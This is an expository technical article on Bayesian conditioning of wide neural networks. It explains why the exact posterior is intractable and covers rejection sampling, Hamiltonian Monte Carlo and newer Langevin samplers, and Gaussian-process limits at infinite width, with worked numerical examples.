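# Conditioning wide neural networks on training data: why the exact posterior is hard to compute and how it is approximated

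## What it means to condition a neural network on data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Ordinary training starts from random weights, changes them step by step until the outputs match a set of labelled examples, and ends with one network. A Bayesian neural network instead starts from a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and adjusts the probability of each setting of the weights according to how well the resulting network fits the examples. The adjusted distribution is the posterior, and a prediction is an average over it. David MacKay's 1992 paper on backpropagation networks and Radford Neal's 1994 thesis are the early references for this approach.

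The posterior takes a lot of computation, but it provides an estimate of uncertainty that a single trained network lacks. Networks that all fit the examples can still disagree about a new input, and the size of their disagreement is the estimate. Whether it is calibrated, so that 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time, depends on whether the prior is reasonable. The same calculation also produces a score, called the evidence, for comparing architectures. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the posterior is useful to theorists. It removes the need to choose a training algorithm and its settings, and when it assumes little noise in the labels, it typically generalises about as well as trained networks do. A theory of the posterior is therefore also a rough theory of what trained networks predict.

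### The network and its prior

The standard case is a fully connected network with L hidden layers of N units each. The input x has N₀ components and the output f(x) is a single number:

h_1(x) = W_1 x

h_ℓ(x) = W_ℓ φ(h_(ℓ−1)(x)), for ℓ = 2, …, L

f(x) = w·φ(h_L(x))

Here each W_ℓ is a matrix of weights, w is the vector of last-layer weights, and φ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function applied to each component separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also add constant offsets, called biases, at each layer. The formulas omit them because they change little in what follows.

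Under the prior, every weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero. The variance is 1/N₀ in the first layer and c/N in all later ones, where c is a constant of order one. The factor 1/N keeps the outputs of a wide network from becoming very large, because each unit sums N terms from the layer below, and with weights of fixed variance its own variance would grow in proportion to N. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, write the same prior with weights of variance 1 and an explicit factor √(c/N) in front of each sum, and choose c so that 1/c is the average of φ(g)² for a standard Gaussian g. For ReLU this gives c = 2. Practitioners draw their starting weights from much the same distribution, and Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, say that reusing this distribution is the most common choice of prior.

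### Bayes' rule for the weights

The data are P training examples, pairs (x_μ, y_μ) of an input and a label. Write θ for all the weights together. The likelihood is the probability of the labels given the weights, and the usual assumption is that each label equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance T:

p(y|θ) = (2πT)^(−P/2) exp[ −(1/2T) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² ]

The exponent is the squared-error loss divided by T, which goes by the name of temperature because the formula has the form of a Boltzmann distribution in physics. As T goes to zero, only networks that reproduce every label exactly keep any probability. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

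p(θ|y) = p(y|θ) p(θ) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ

The normalising constant Z, called the evidence or, in physics, the partition function, is the average likelihood of the training labels over networks drawn from the prior. For a new input x₀, the posterior predictive is the distribution of f(x₀) over networks drawn from the posterior. Its mean is used as the prediction, and its variance measures the prediction's uncertainty.

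Computing Z or the posterior predictive means integrating over every weight in the network, a task Roberts and Yaida call "a gigantic integral". A modest network with N₀ = 784 (an image of 28 by 28 pixels), N = 200 and L = 3 has 237,000 weights. They object to replacing the integral with the single best-fitting setting of the weights, because a wide network has a continuum of best fits, and the one a search finds depends on where it started and how it moved.

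Even the smallest possible network has this problem. With one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinearity, the network computes f(x) = w·a·x, where w and a are its two weights. If we condition it at zero temperature on the single example x = 1, y = 2, every pair with wa = 2 fits perfectly, so the posterior over weights lies along the two branches of a hyperbola. No bell-shaped distribution in the plane resembles this posterior, yet all of these networks compute the same function, f(x) = 2x.

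### From weights to functions

The example suggests working with the outputs instead of the weights. We can do this because the likelihood depends on the weights only through the P outputs f(x_1), …, f(x_P). Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, formally assume this and note that the assumption covers both the usual classification likelihood and the Gaussian one.

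Let f_D stand for the vector of outputs on the training inputs and f₀ for the output on x₀. Drawing weights from the prior and running the network induces a joint distribution p(f_D, f₀), the function-space prior. Bayes' rule in function space reads

p(f₀|y) = ∫ p(y|f_D) p(f_D, f₀) df_D / ∫ p(y|f_D) p(f_D) df_D

At zero temperature this reduces to p(y, f₀)/p(y), the joint prior evaluated at the observed labels and renormalised. Roberts and Yaida show that the result equals the average over the weight posterior. The only property of networks their proof uses is that, once the weights are fixed, the output on one input does not depend on the outputs on others. The equivalence is a textbook result for models that are linear in their weights, and *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) uses it to replace a linearised network with a Gaussian process, a random function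 whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

Width, depth and activation function now enter only through the prior p(f_D, f₀). Baglioni and colleagues write that "the whole complexity of the learning problem" lies in computing it. The number of variables has dropped from 237,000 to P + 1, but the prior over outputs, unlike the prior over weights, has no simple formula in general.

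### Conditioning a Gaussian

There is one case in which everything is explicit, and most of the approximations to come start from it. Suppose the function-space prior is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K, the kernel, as happens when N goes to infinity with L and P fixed. Let K_D be the P × P block of covariances between training inputs, k the vector of covariances between x₀ and the training inputs, and A = K_D + T·I, where I is the identity matrix. Then the posterior predictive is Gaussian too, with

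mean = k·A⁻¹y

variance = K(x₀, x₀) − k·A⁻¹k

and the evidence satisfies

log Z = −½ y·A⁻¹y − ½ log det A − (P/2) log 2π

Suppose the outputs at one training input and one test input each have prior variance 1, with covariance 0.8 between them, and the training label is y = 2. At zero temperature, the predicted mean at the test input is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. At T = 0.25, the data have less influence, so the mean is 1.6/1.25 = 1.28 and the variance is 0.488. The label affects the mean but not the variance, which depends only on the inputs and T. This property is specific to Gaussian priors, and finite networks depart from it.

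The evidence formula can be used to compare architectures. For the single label y = 2 at T = 0, the evidence is about 0.0003 when the prior variance K of the output is 0.25, 0.12 when K = 4, and 0.04 when K = 100. A prior with a tiny variance gives the label very little probability, and one with a huge variance spreads its probability over too many other possible labels. The evidence is highest at K = y², which is 4 here. Roberts and Yaida present this as an automatic Occam's razor, since a model flexible enough to explain anything must assign a low probability to each thing it could explain. The ratio of two models' evidences, the Bayes factor, is the amount by which the data should shift one's relative belief in them. Statisticians also maximise the evidence over the kernel's parameters, which is called empirical Bayes. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* describes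 this procedure as generally giving impressive predictive performance for Gaussian processes.

### The random kernel

A finite network does not have a Gaussian function-space prior, but it is only one step away from one. Fix all the hidden weights W_1, …, W_L and leave the last layer w random. The vector φ(h_L(x)) is then a fixed list of N numbers for each input, and f(x) is a sum of N independent Gaussians with those numbers as coefficients. So the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

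Φ(x, x′) = (c/N) φ(h_L(x))·φ(h_L(x′))

On the training inputs and x₀ together, Φ is a matrix of size P + 1. It varies with the hidden weights, which makes it a random kernel, and its average under the prior is K. (Hanin and Jiang use the name conjugate kernel, Baglioni and colleagues empirical kernel.)

The same argument applies to the lower layers. Given the kernel of one layer, the N units of the next are independent draws from a Gaussian with that covariance, and their activations determine the next kernel. A chain of L random matrices therefore replaces all the hidden weights. The chain starts from the inner products of the inputs divided by N₀, and each matrix depends only on the one before.

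For any fixed Φ, the conditioning formulas above apply with Φ in place of K. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the weight-space version, in which the posterior over the last layer given the hidden weights is that of Bayesian linear regression and has a closed form. The full posterior predictive is a mixture of such Gaussians, one for each kernel, weighted by the kernel's prior probability times its evidence.

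The labels can thus change which kernels are likely. As an artificial example, suppose the variance Φ of the output on the one training input is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal prior probability. After an exact observation of y = 2, the larger value has probability 0.89, and the mean of Φ rises from 1 to 1.39. If the label is 0.5 instead, the smaller value has probability 0.59. Feature learning here means such a change in the hidden-layer kernel caused by the training labels. If Φ could take only one value, the labels could not change it.

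The same structure yields the identity on which much of the theory rests. It is convenient to compute the posterior predictive through its characteristic function, the posterior average of exp(−iκf₀), because knowing this for every real κ is equivalent to knowing the distribution. By Bayes' rule it equals Z(κ)/Z(0), where Z(κ) is the prior average of the likelihood times exp(−iκf₀). The squared error in the likelihood is awkward to average, but a Gaussian integral over an auxiliary variable p_μ makes each factor linear in the output:

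exp[ −(y_μ − f(x_μ))²/2T ] ∝ ∫ exp[ −T p_μ²/2 + i p_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ)) ] dp_μ

There is one such variable per training example. Collect them in a vector p and set v = (p, κ), with P + 1 entries. The outputs now appear only in the factor exp(−i v·(f_D, f₀)). Given the hidden weights these outputs are Gaussian with covariance Φ, so averaging over the last layer turns the factor into exp(−½ vᵀΦv). What remains is an average over the hidden weights, that is, over Φ:

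Z(κ) ∝ ∫ exp( −½T|p|² + i p·y ) E[ exp(−½ vᵀΦv) ] dp

The constants in front cancel in the ratio Z(κ)/Z(0). Hanin and Jiang prove the identity in this form and describe it as fairly standard. It holds at any width for any model whose last layer is linear with Gaussian weights, and the limit T → 0 can be taken directly. If Φ always equals K, the integral over p is Gaussian and yields the earlier formulas for the mean, variance and evidence.

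### Wick pairing and cumulants

How far is a network's prior from Gaussian? The usual measure compares averages of products of outputs. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, Wick's theorem expresses every such average through the covariances: split the variables into pairs in all possible ways, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add up. Four variables have three pairings,

E[z₁z₂z₃z₄] = K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃

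and six have fifteen. With the two inputs from before, which have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, the average of f(x₁)²f(x₀)² under the prior is 1 × 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28.

The fourth cumulant is a four-point average minus the three pairings. It is zero for a Gaussian, and Roberts and Yaida call it perhaps the simplest measure of non-Gaussianity. For a single output it is E[f⁴] − 3(E[f²])². The two-weight network f = wa at x = 1, with both weights standard Gaussians, has E[f²] = 1 and E[f⁴] = 3 × 3 = 9, so its fourth cumulant is 6. Its large outputs are much more common than those of a Gaussian with the same variance.

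The excess comes from the randomness of the kernel. Given Φ, the output f is Gaussian and the average of f⁴ is 3Φ². Averaging over Φ and subtracting 3(E[Φ])² gives the fourth cumulant, which is three times the variance of Φ. The output is therefore non-Gaussian exactly when the kernel fluctuates. In the linear example widened to N hidden units, Φ is the mean of N squared standard Gaussians, so its variance is 2/N and the fourth cumulant is 6/N, or 0.06 at N = 100. In nonlinear networks of fixed depth, the fourth cumulant also shrinks as the width grows, and higher cumulants shrink faster.

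### Why the integral is hard

Hanin and Jiang call exact inference "generally intractable" at finite width, and Hron and colleagues write of the "notorious difficulty" of obtaining posterior approximations and checking that they are exact. Inference is hard in weight space because hundreds of thousands of variables pass through L nonlinear layers, and the weights that fit the data well lie on curved sets like the hyperbola above, but in far more dimensions.

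The kernel identity replaces this problem with two others. The first is the integral over p, which has as many dimensions as there are training examples. For P = 100 examples, a grid of ten points per axis would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Random sampling also works poorly, because the factor exp(i p·y) oscillates and the contributions largely cancel. The second is the average E[exp(−½ vᵀΦv)], which requires the distribution of Φ. In a linear network, each kernel follows a Wishart distribution given the kernel below it. This is the known distribution of a sum of outer products of Gaussian vectors. Baglioni and colleagues report that no such exact description is available for nonlinear activations at finite width.

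The distribution of the kernel is the more basic of the two obstacles. Baglioni and colleagues observe that if the average can be written as an integral, over a few numbers, of exponentials at most quadratic in v, then the integral over p becomes Gaussian for any P. The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden layer. For each fixed v, vᵀΦv has the same distribution as q·vᵀKv, where q is a single random number, the mean of N squared standard Gaussians. The P-dimensional integral then reduces to the conditioning formulas with kernel qK, followed by a one-dimensional integral over q. With a nonlinear activation function, the distribution of vᵀΦv/vᵀKv generally changes with the direction of v, and the reduction is no longer exact.

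## Sampling a finite network's posterior by brute force

### Rejection sampling

A direct way around the integral is to draw networks from the posterior and average their predictions. Rejection sampling does this exactly. Draw all the weights from the prior, run the network on the P training inputs, and keep the weights with probability

a(θ) = exp[ −(1/2T) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² ]

The acceptance probability a(θ) is the likelihood without its constant factor (2πT)^(−P/2), so it equals 1 for a perfect fit and is smaller otherwise. The chance of drawing a particular θ and then keeping it is proportional to p(θ)·a(θ), which is the posterior density up to a constant. The networks that are kept are therefore independent draws from the exact posterior.

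The acceptance rate is the prior average of the acceptance probability a(θ). The evidence Z is the prior average of the likelihood, so the acceptance rate equals (2πT)^(P/2)·Z. Counting accepted proposals therefore estimates Z, with a relative error of about one over the square root of the count.

Hron and colleagues used the method on a small dataset with networks of three hidden layers, an S-shaped activation function and T = 0.01. They drew 2 million proposals at each width and kept 3,187 at N = 1, 6,796 at N = 10, 8,348 at N = 100 and 8,596 at N = 1,000, so the acceptance rate rose from 0.16% to 0.43%. Because the noise level and the data are the same throughout, the ratio of these two rates, 2.7, is the Bayes factor for width 1,000 over width 1. The rate levels off because the distribution of outputs approaches a limit as the width grows, and they also prove that the posterior converges.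 The widest network has more than 2 million weights and the narrowest only a handful, so a large number of weights does not by itself make rejection sampling fail, because acceptance depends only on the outputs at the P training inputs.

More training examples do make it fail. For a wide network, whose function-space prior is nearly Gaussian, the evidence formula gives

acceptance rate = det(I + K_D/T)^(−1/2) · exp(−½ y·A⁻¹y)

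With one example, prior variance 1, label y = 1 and T = 0.01, the acceptance rate is 6.1%. If the outputs at different training inputs are uncorrelated, each further example of this kind multiplies the rate by 0.061. The rate is 0.37% for two examples, 7 × 10⁻¹³ for ten, and about 10⁻¹²² for a hundred. A machine testing a billion networks per second would accept one about every 25 minutes with ten examples, and one roughly every 70 million years with twenty.

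The acceptance rate still falls as examples are added when inputs are correlated, but more slowly, because an example whose output is almost determined by the others adds little to the determinant. If the labels really contain noise of variance T, even the function that generated them is accepted with a probability of only about e^(−P/2), which is 2 × 10⁻²² for a hundred examples. Dividing the temperature T by 100 cuts the acceptance rate by about a factor of ten for each non-redundant example, and at T = 0 no samples are accepted.

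### Hardness inherited from training

A cleverer sampler probably can't avoid this waste on every dataset. At zero temperature, each posterior sample is a set of weights that fits the training data exactly. If a sampler ran quickly on every dataset, we could therefore quickly determine whether a fit exists by running it and checking whether the result fits.

That decision problem, finding weights with total error below a threshold, was already known to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, show that it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. Problems equivalent to this one are called ∃ℝ-complete, and most complexity theorists expect them to be harder than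 anything in NP. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, extend the result to ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with just two inputs and two outputs. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the problem might be undecidable for activation functions that polynomials cannot describe.

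These results concern the worst dataset for a network that may be too small to fit it, so we can infer little from them about typical wide networks. Finding one exact fit is easy when a network has one hidden layer with at least as many units, N, as training examples, P. For random hidden weights, the P × N matrix of activations usually has rank P, so solving a linear system for the last layer gives an exact fit. But sampling must produce all solutions in the right proportions, and neither the hardness results nor this construction shows how difficult that is.

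### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling makes no use of failed proposals. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead moves repeatedly from one set of weights to another nearby, following rules that make the long-run fraction of time spent in each region equal to that region's posterior probability. The rules use only ratios of posterior densities, so the unknown constant Z cancels.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the version that researchers usually treat as the reference for neural networks. It uses the gradient to make long moves where a random walk would make short ones. Define an energy

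U(θ) = −log p(y|θ) − log p(θ)

which, up to a constant, is the squared error divided by 2T plus a penalty on large weights. Now picture a particle sliding over a landscape of height U. Give each weight a momentum, collect the momenta in a vector m, and define the total energy H = U(θ) + ½|m|². One iteration has three steps:

1. Draw every component of m from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate the motion with "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one updates m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(θ), then θ ← θ + Δm, then m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(θ) again.
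3. At the end of the trajectory, accept the new θ with probability min(1, exp(H_before − H_after)). Otherwise keep the old θ and count it again.

Exact motion would conserve H, so every proposal would be accepted. Finite steps introduce an error, which the acceptance test corrects. For a single weight with U = θ²/2, starting at θ = 1 and m = 0.5, one step with Δ = 0.5 gives θ = 1.125 and m = −0.031. The total energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the new point is accepted with probability 0.99. In a large network, such errors accumulate over all the weights, so Δ has to be much smaller.

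The trajectory also has to be long enough to reach a substantially different network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, recommend a length of πα/2, where α is the prior standard deviation of a weight. If the posterior were Gaussian with standard deviation α, the particle would oscillate, and this length would be a quarter of its period. Its new position would then depend only on its starting momentum, which was drawn at random, so the new position would be an independent sample. A network's posterior is not Gaussian, but they found that most weights have nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior.

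### The 2021 reference run

Izmailov and colleagues set out to sample the posterior of a realistic network as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. Their main test used a 20-layer convolutional network (a ResNet-20) and 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, and used a smooth activation function to raise the acceptance rate. Every weight had prior variance 1/5. With Δ = 10⁻⁵, the quarter-period rule gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, each requiring the gradient over all the images. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. This took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 to train one network in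 the ordinary way.

Izmailov and colleagues checked whether the chains had converged using the standard diagnostic, R-hat, which compares the variance of all chains pooled together with the average variance within a chain. R-hat is close to 1 if every chain covers the same range and larger if the chains are stuck in different places. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted class probabilities on test data, and for 98% on a second problem, classifying film reviews with a recurrent network. Most individual weights also had a small R-hat, but some had a very large one, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space while making similar predictions.

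They then used the HMC samples to evaluate methods that need less computation. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starts. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight by optimisation. Stochastic-gradient samplers run a chain using gradients from small batches of data and skip the acceptance test. In the table, agreement is the share of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class, and distance is the average total variation distance between their predicted probabilities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

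| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 |
| Single trained network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 |

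The deep ensemble, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the HMC predictions than the variational method did. Accuracy can be a misleading way to judge a sampler. The method in the last row matches HMC's accuracy almost exactly, but its predicted probabilities are further from HMC's than one HMC chain's are from those of the others. A better approximation to the posterior also does not always predict better when the test data differ from the training data. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, HMC was less accurate than most of its rivals, at 70.9% against 77.0% for the ensemble.

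An earlier paper reported that neural-network posteriors predict well only after artificial sharpening. Izmailov and colleagues found no need for sharpening without data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, and they attribute most of the earlier effect to augmentation.

HMC takes a lot of computation even on smaller problems. Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, sampled a convolutional network with 232,444 parameters and only 584 training images. The run took 170 hours on two A100 GPUs, while a variational fit took 40 minutes on one and had a slightly lower test error (3.9% against 4.2%). The 97.6% acceptance rate is weak evidence that the sampler explored the posterior well, because its trajectories of 50 steps of size 10⁻⁴ were about 30 times shorter than the quarter-period rule would give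 for their prior. They also kept only one state in 1,000 to reduce the correlation between samples.

### Symmetry, separated modes and full-data gradients

Some of the difficulty comes from the labelling of hidden units. If we swap two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function and has the same prior density. With N units in each of L layers, every solution has up to (N!)^L equivalent copies, or about 4 × 10²⁶ for two layers of 16 units.

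A chain does not need to visit all these copies, since they make identical predictions, but the copies make convergence hard to check. Two chains may sample the same functions perfectly and still give different distributions for the weights of unit 7, because unit 7 plays a different role in each. This harmless difference could explain some of the large weight-space R-hat values in the 2021 run. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call diagnostics on the weights uninformative for this reason, but warn that diagnostics on the predictions can also mislead by favouring chains that all look alike.

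Separated modes are a more serious problem. They occur even in the two-weight network f(x) = wax, conditioned on x = 1, y = 2 with T = 0.01 and standard Gaussian priors. The posterior concentrates near the two branches of the hyperbola wa = 2, where U is as low as about 2. Any continuous path between the branches has to cross wa = 0, where the output is zero and U is at least 200. The particle would need about 198 units of kinetic energy to cross, and a random draw of its two momenta supplies that much with probability e^(−198), or about 10⁻⁸⁶. Staying on one branch does no harm here, because both compute f(x) = 2x. In a larger network, the regions on either side of a barrier may compute different functions, and then a chain that stays in one of them gives the wrong posterior predictive.

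How often this happens is less clear. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that, for a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one, and they infer that large parts of the posterior are connected. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from pooling chains. For a convolutional network with 7,452 parameters trained on pictures of clothing, single chains averaged 76.7% accuracy and the pooled chains reached 88.5%, which suggests that single chains did not cover the whole posterior. On film reviews, however, with a network of 106,190 parameters, single chains did as well as the pool. The chains were much shorter than those of Izmailov and colleagues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of barriers.

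Computing gradients on all the data takes a lot of computation even when the chain mixes well. In the 2021 run, batches of 80 images would have reduced the computation per gradient by a factor of 512. But a batch gradient is noisy, and the noise changes the distribution the chain converges to. The acceptance test could correct this error, but it also requires computing the likelihood of the full dataset.

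### Samplers of 2025 and 2026

Most recent samplers start each chain from a trained network, run many chains in parallel and drop the acceptance test. The microcanonical Langevin ensembles of Sommer and colleagues are a good example. Writing d for the number of weights, each chain follows

dθ = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ)[ ∇log p(θ|y)/(d−1) dt + η dW ]

Here u is a unit vector, dW is random noise and η sets the strength of the noise. The factor I − uuᵀ removes any change in the length of u, so the particle moves at constant speed and the gradient changes only its direction. In continuous time, the posterior is a stationary distribution of this motion for any η.

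Sommer and colleagues accept the bias from finite steps in exchange for speed. Energy errors grow with the number of weights, so a sampler with an acceptance test needs smaller steps in larger networks. They argue that without the test, moderately small steps make the bias negligible next to the errors from bad starting points and too few samples. Each chain uses a fixed 60,000 steps and 120,000 gradient evaluations. In their scaling tests, the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, needed around 1.1 million gradient evaluations for the same number of samples. On a protein dataset, with two hidden layers of 16 units, their sampler took 20 minutes instead of 153 and gave slightly better predictions. Their largest network had 106,190 parameters.

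Going further required batch gradients. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, prove that the motion keeps the right stationary distribution if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, and that unequal noise biases it. Real batch noise is very unequal, so they track the noise in each component of the gradient and rescale the weights to even it out. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with unequal noise, this reduced their measure of squared bias from 0.245 to 0.038, against 0.0001 with exact gradients. They also reject any step whose energy error is unusually large compared with recent steps. This takes less computation than HMC's acceptance test, but it does not make the sampler exact.

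With these changes they sampled the posteriors of a ResNet-18 image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, a small language model with 10.8 million and a vision transformer with 22 million. On CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18 reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. An older stochastic-gradient sampler with cyclical steps did equally well on that task but worse on the vision transformer.

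Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the batch error in another way, by going through the batches in one order and then in reverse so that the leading errors cancel. They prove that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size for well-behaved landscapes with a single minimum. A neural network does not have such a landscape, so they change the target by adding a penalty |θ − θ*|²/2ρ² that holds the chain near a trained solution θ*. Sampling then takes 40 passes through the data, twice as many as training. Paulin and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting distribution can be far from the full posterior, and they combine several trained solutions to improve it.

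Sommer and Rügamer collect the largest recent sampling runs. In their table, the largest network with every weight sampled is a convolutional network with 73 million parameters. That run used the method of Paulin and colleagues. In a run on the language model Llama 3, the chain covered 218 million of the 8 billion parameters. Sommer and Rügamer conclude that sampling now takes about as much computation as training, although predicting with all the samples can take up to 1,000 times as much as predicting with a single network.

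This takes far less computation than the 60 million passes of 2021, but chains that start from trained networks and stay nearby explore only the regions around those networks. Pooling the chains gives each one the same weight, whereas the true posterior weights each region by its probability. The usual scores, accuracy and predictive likelihood on test data, do not reveal this error. Sommer and Rügamer concede that no one can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation, and Baglioni and colleagues found that a deep network's chain can look settled for millions of steps before it moves to another region.

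## Infinite width: exact conditioning by Gaussian process regression

When the network is infinitely wide, its prior over functions is a Gaussian process, so the formulas for conditioning Gaussians give the posterior predictive without sampling.

### Why the prior becomes Gaussian

Radford Neal gave the argument for one hidden layer in 1994. The output f(x) is a sum of N terms w_i φ(h_i(x)), one for each hidden unit. The units' weights are independent and identically distributed, so the terms are too, each with mean zero and variance of order 1/N. Because this variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that the sum tends to a Gaussian as N grows. For several inputs, each unit contributes a vector with one entry per input, and the multivariate theorem implies that the outputs become jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is K(x, x′) = c·E[φ(h(x))φ(h(x′))], averaged over the weights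 of a single hidden unit.

With more layers the terms are no longer independent, because all the second-layer units depend on the same first-layer activations. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, avoid this problem by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Once the first layer is infinite, the second-layer units are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, and therefore independent, so the theorem applies again. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, prove the same limit when all layers widen together, at any rates, which is closer to practice. Their proof requires a continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly. ReLU and most other common activation functions meet this condition, but an exponential does not. The limiting process is called the neural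 network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

The chain of random kernels gives another way to see why the limit exists. Given the kernel below it, each kernel has a variance proportional to 1/N, so the chain becomes a fixed sequence as N goes to infinity. Write K^(ℓ) for the covariance of a single unit's input h_ℓ. Then

K^(1)(x, x′) = x·x′/N₀

K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = c·E[φ(u)φ(u′)]

where u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and with the variances and covariance that K^(ℓ) assigns to x and x′. The kernel of the network's output is K = K^(L+1).

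### One step of the recursion for ReLU

For ReLU with c = 2, the average has a closed form. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is the correlation between u and u′. Then

K^(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = (1/π)·√(K^(ℓ)(x, x)·K^(ℓ)(x′, x′))·[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

If x = x′, then θ = 0 and the layer leaves the variance unchanged, which is why c = 2 was chosen. For two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, θ = π/3 and the bracket is 0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5 = 1.913. Dividing by π gives 0.609, the covariance of the two outputs in a network with one hidden layer. If we condition at zero temperature on the label y = 2 at the first input, the Gaussian formulas give a predicted mean of 0.609 × 2 = 1.22 at the second input, with variance 1 − 0.609² = 0.63.

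The correlation rises to 0.684 with two hidden layers and 0.738 with three. The correlation of any two inputs tends to 1 with depth, so a very deep kernel of this kind barely distinguishes them. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy then drops towards chance, because the remaining differences are too small for the computer's number format to represent. Their most accurate kernels had weight and bias variances close to those for which the kernel approaches its limit most slowly as depth increases.

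For some activation functions, the average has no closed form, so its two-dimensional integral must be computed numerically. Lee and colleagues rescale all inputs to the same length, tabulate the integral once on a grid of variances and correlations, and look up the value for each pair of inputs at each layer. Computing the whole matrix this way usually takes less time than solving the linear system that follows.

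### Convergence of the posterior

Conditioning can magnify small differences between priors, so a nearly Gaussian prior does not guarantee a posterior close to the one computed from the Gaussian prior. Hron and colleagues show that the exact function-space posteriors converge in distribution to the posterior computed from the limiting prior if two conditions hold. The first is that the function-space priors converge in distribution as N grows. The second is that the likelihood is the same bounded, continuous function ℓ of the training outputs at every width and has a positive average under the limiting prior.

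The proof is short. Convergence in distribution means that the average of every bounded continuous function g converges. By Bayes' rule, the posterior average of g is a ratio of two prior averages:

E[g(f) | y] = E[g(f)·ℓ(f_D)] / E[ℓ(f_D)]

The functions g·ℓ and ℓ are bounded and continuous, so the numerator and the denominator converge. The denominator's limit is positive, so the ratio converges to the ratio of the limits. The result covers Gaussian noise at any T > 0 and the usual likelihood for class labels. It does not cover exact fits, because the Gaussian likelihood is unbounded at T = 0.

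The theorem assumes that the dataset stays fixed as the width grows. For any given P examples, the approximation is good beyond some width, but the theorem does not give that width as a function of P. The approximation is more sensitive to errors in the prior for larger datasets because the denominator, which is the evidence up to a constant factor, shrinks rapidly as examples accumulate. A small error in the prior near the observed labels can then be large relative to the denominator. If P grows in proportion to N, the conclusion can fail, as exactly solvable linear networks show.

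Means and variances need an extra condition to converge because they are averages of unbounded functions. For example, a random variable that equals N with probability 1/N and zero otherwise converges in distribution to zero as N grows, but its mean is always 1. Hron and colleagues show that the posterior average of an unbounded continuous function converges if the prior average of its absolute value converges to the average under the limiting prior, which must be finite. The predictive mean and variance at x₀ converge if the prior variance of f(x₀) converges to K(x₀, x₀).

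In *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, Celli and Peccati (2025) prove that, for a fixed depth and a fixed list of inputs, the prior of a network of width N is within a constant times 1/N of its Gaussian limit, and that no better rate is possible. They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The random kernel fluctuates by about 1/√N, but to first order its upward and downward fluctuations cancel, which leaves an error proportional to their square. A bound of the same order holds for the posterior if the likelihood is bounded and continuous.

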